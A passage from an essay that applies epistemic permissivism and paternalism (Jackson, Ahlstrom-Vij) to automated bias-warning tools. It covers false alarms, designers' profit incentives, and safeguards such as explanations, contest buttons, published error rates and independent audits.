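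*Epistemic Paternalism, Epistemic Permissivism, and Standpoint Epistemology* (Jackson, 2020) starts from permissivism, the view that two people can share the same evidence, disagree, and both be rational. Palaeontologists, for instance, may agree on the evidence but disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. People can differ in how they weigh evidence and in how they balance believing truths against avoiding errors. Someone who cares more about avoiding errors will want more evidence before she believes anything.

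Jackson applies this to a judge who considers withholding evidence, expecting the jury to draw the wrong conclusion from it. The jurors may be using a different, equally legitimate standard. They might even notice that the butler could have committed the crime when the judge had thought only of Smith. Jackson's strongest claim is that when the evidence permits several attitudes, it is always epistemically wrong to interfere to move someone from one to another. Her weaker claims are that such interference is often wrong, and that disagreement by itself gives the judge no good reason to interfere.

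A critic could object that the judge wants the jurors to be right, and that rational people can be wrong. Jackson answers that in such a case the evidence doesn't make the truth obvious, so the judge can't know that interfering would bring the jurors closer to it. Her argument won't persuade philosophers who deny that evidence ever permits more than one attitude.

Jackson makes an exception for jurors who make basic mathematical errors or reason in a badly biased way. Designers of bias warnings can rely on this exception when a warning is correct, but a false alarm treats a legitimate way of weighing evidence as a defect. Her argument also concerns people who share the same evidence, and someone who has read only one side doesn't yet share it with anyone who has read both. Suggesting another article to that reader is therefore easier to defend than telling a woman who has read all twelve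 articles that her conclusion shows bias, since she may have given more weight to large trials than her relative did.

Ahlstrom-Vij defends epistemic paternalism but puts the burden of proof on whoever interferes. They need good reason to believe that the interference will make at least one person epistemically better off and nobody worse off. A tool with many false alarms meets this condition only if those alarms are harmless. A mistaken label may be harmless if the user can tell it is wrong, but it does harm if it sends her from good sources to bad ones.

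The designer's interests make errors more likely. Suppose a company earns money each time someone follows a link in a warning. In the first row of the example, it could lower its threshold so that the tool caught 90 per cent of misleading searches but wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the others. The tool would then give 270 correct warnings and 280 false ones. If people followed the links at the same rate, the company's income would rise by about 45 per cent, and it could truthfully advertise that the tool caught more bias than before.

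### Safeguards

The simplest protection is to state the reason for each warning. The woman can check "You have opened three articles, and all three oppose homework", but she can't check "you may be biased". User tests of explanations have not been very encouraging. Few users of Iffy-Or-Not, for example, looked at its reasons for highlighting a passage. Lim and colleagues also cite a study in which people tended to adopt an AI system's credibility ratings even when their own judgement had been right and the system's wrong.

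Letting users see the item itself seems to help more. Rieger and colleagues found signs that misplaced labels deter people only when the page also hides the results.

People should also be able to contest a warning or switch it off. Rieger and colleagues tested only a button that revealed one hidden result at a time, which overrides the tool without correcting it. Iffy-Or-Not lets readers flag passages themselves and give a reason, which helps more when the tool misses a problem than when it raises a false alarm. None of these experiments tested whether an off switch or a way to dispute warnings protects people from mistaken ones. Researchers could easily test this by giving wrong warnings to two groups and a "this is wrong" button to only one of them.

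Published error rates are useful only if they show how many warnings are wrong and how many misleading searches the tool misses, preferably for different groups of people. Overall accuracy is not enough. The invented tool is right about 80 per cent of searches whether 300 or 100 in every 1,000 are misleading, but the share of its warnings that are false rises from 37 to 69 per cent. In the second case, a tool that never warned anyone would be right 90 per cent of the time. Lim and colleagues told their users that the model behind Iffy-Or-Not was on average 84 per cent accurate, and Das and colleagues gave CobWeb's users a similar figure. Neither study had a comparison group without the figure, so we don't know whether it made anyone more careful.

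None of these studies tested an independent audit either, which would be the best protection against a company that profits from its own warnings. An auditor could take a random sample of searches and ask several people with different views to judge whether each one was misleading, without telling them whether the tool had given a warning. With 200 warnings in the sample, the estimated share of false alarms would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. The auditor would also need searches without warnings, to find misleading searches that the tool missed. Because strangers would read people's searches, users should be able to refuse, even though the audit would then leave out some of the people most likely to object to the warnings.
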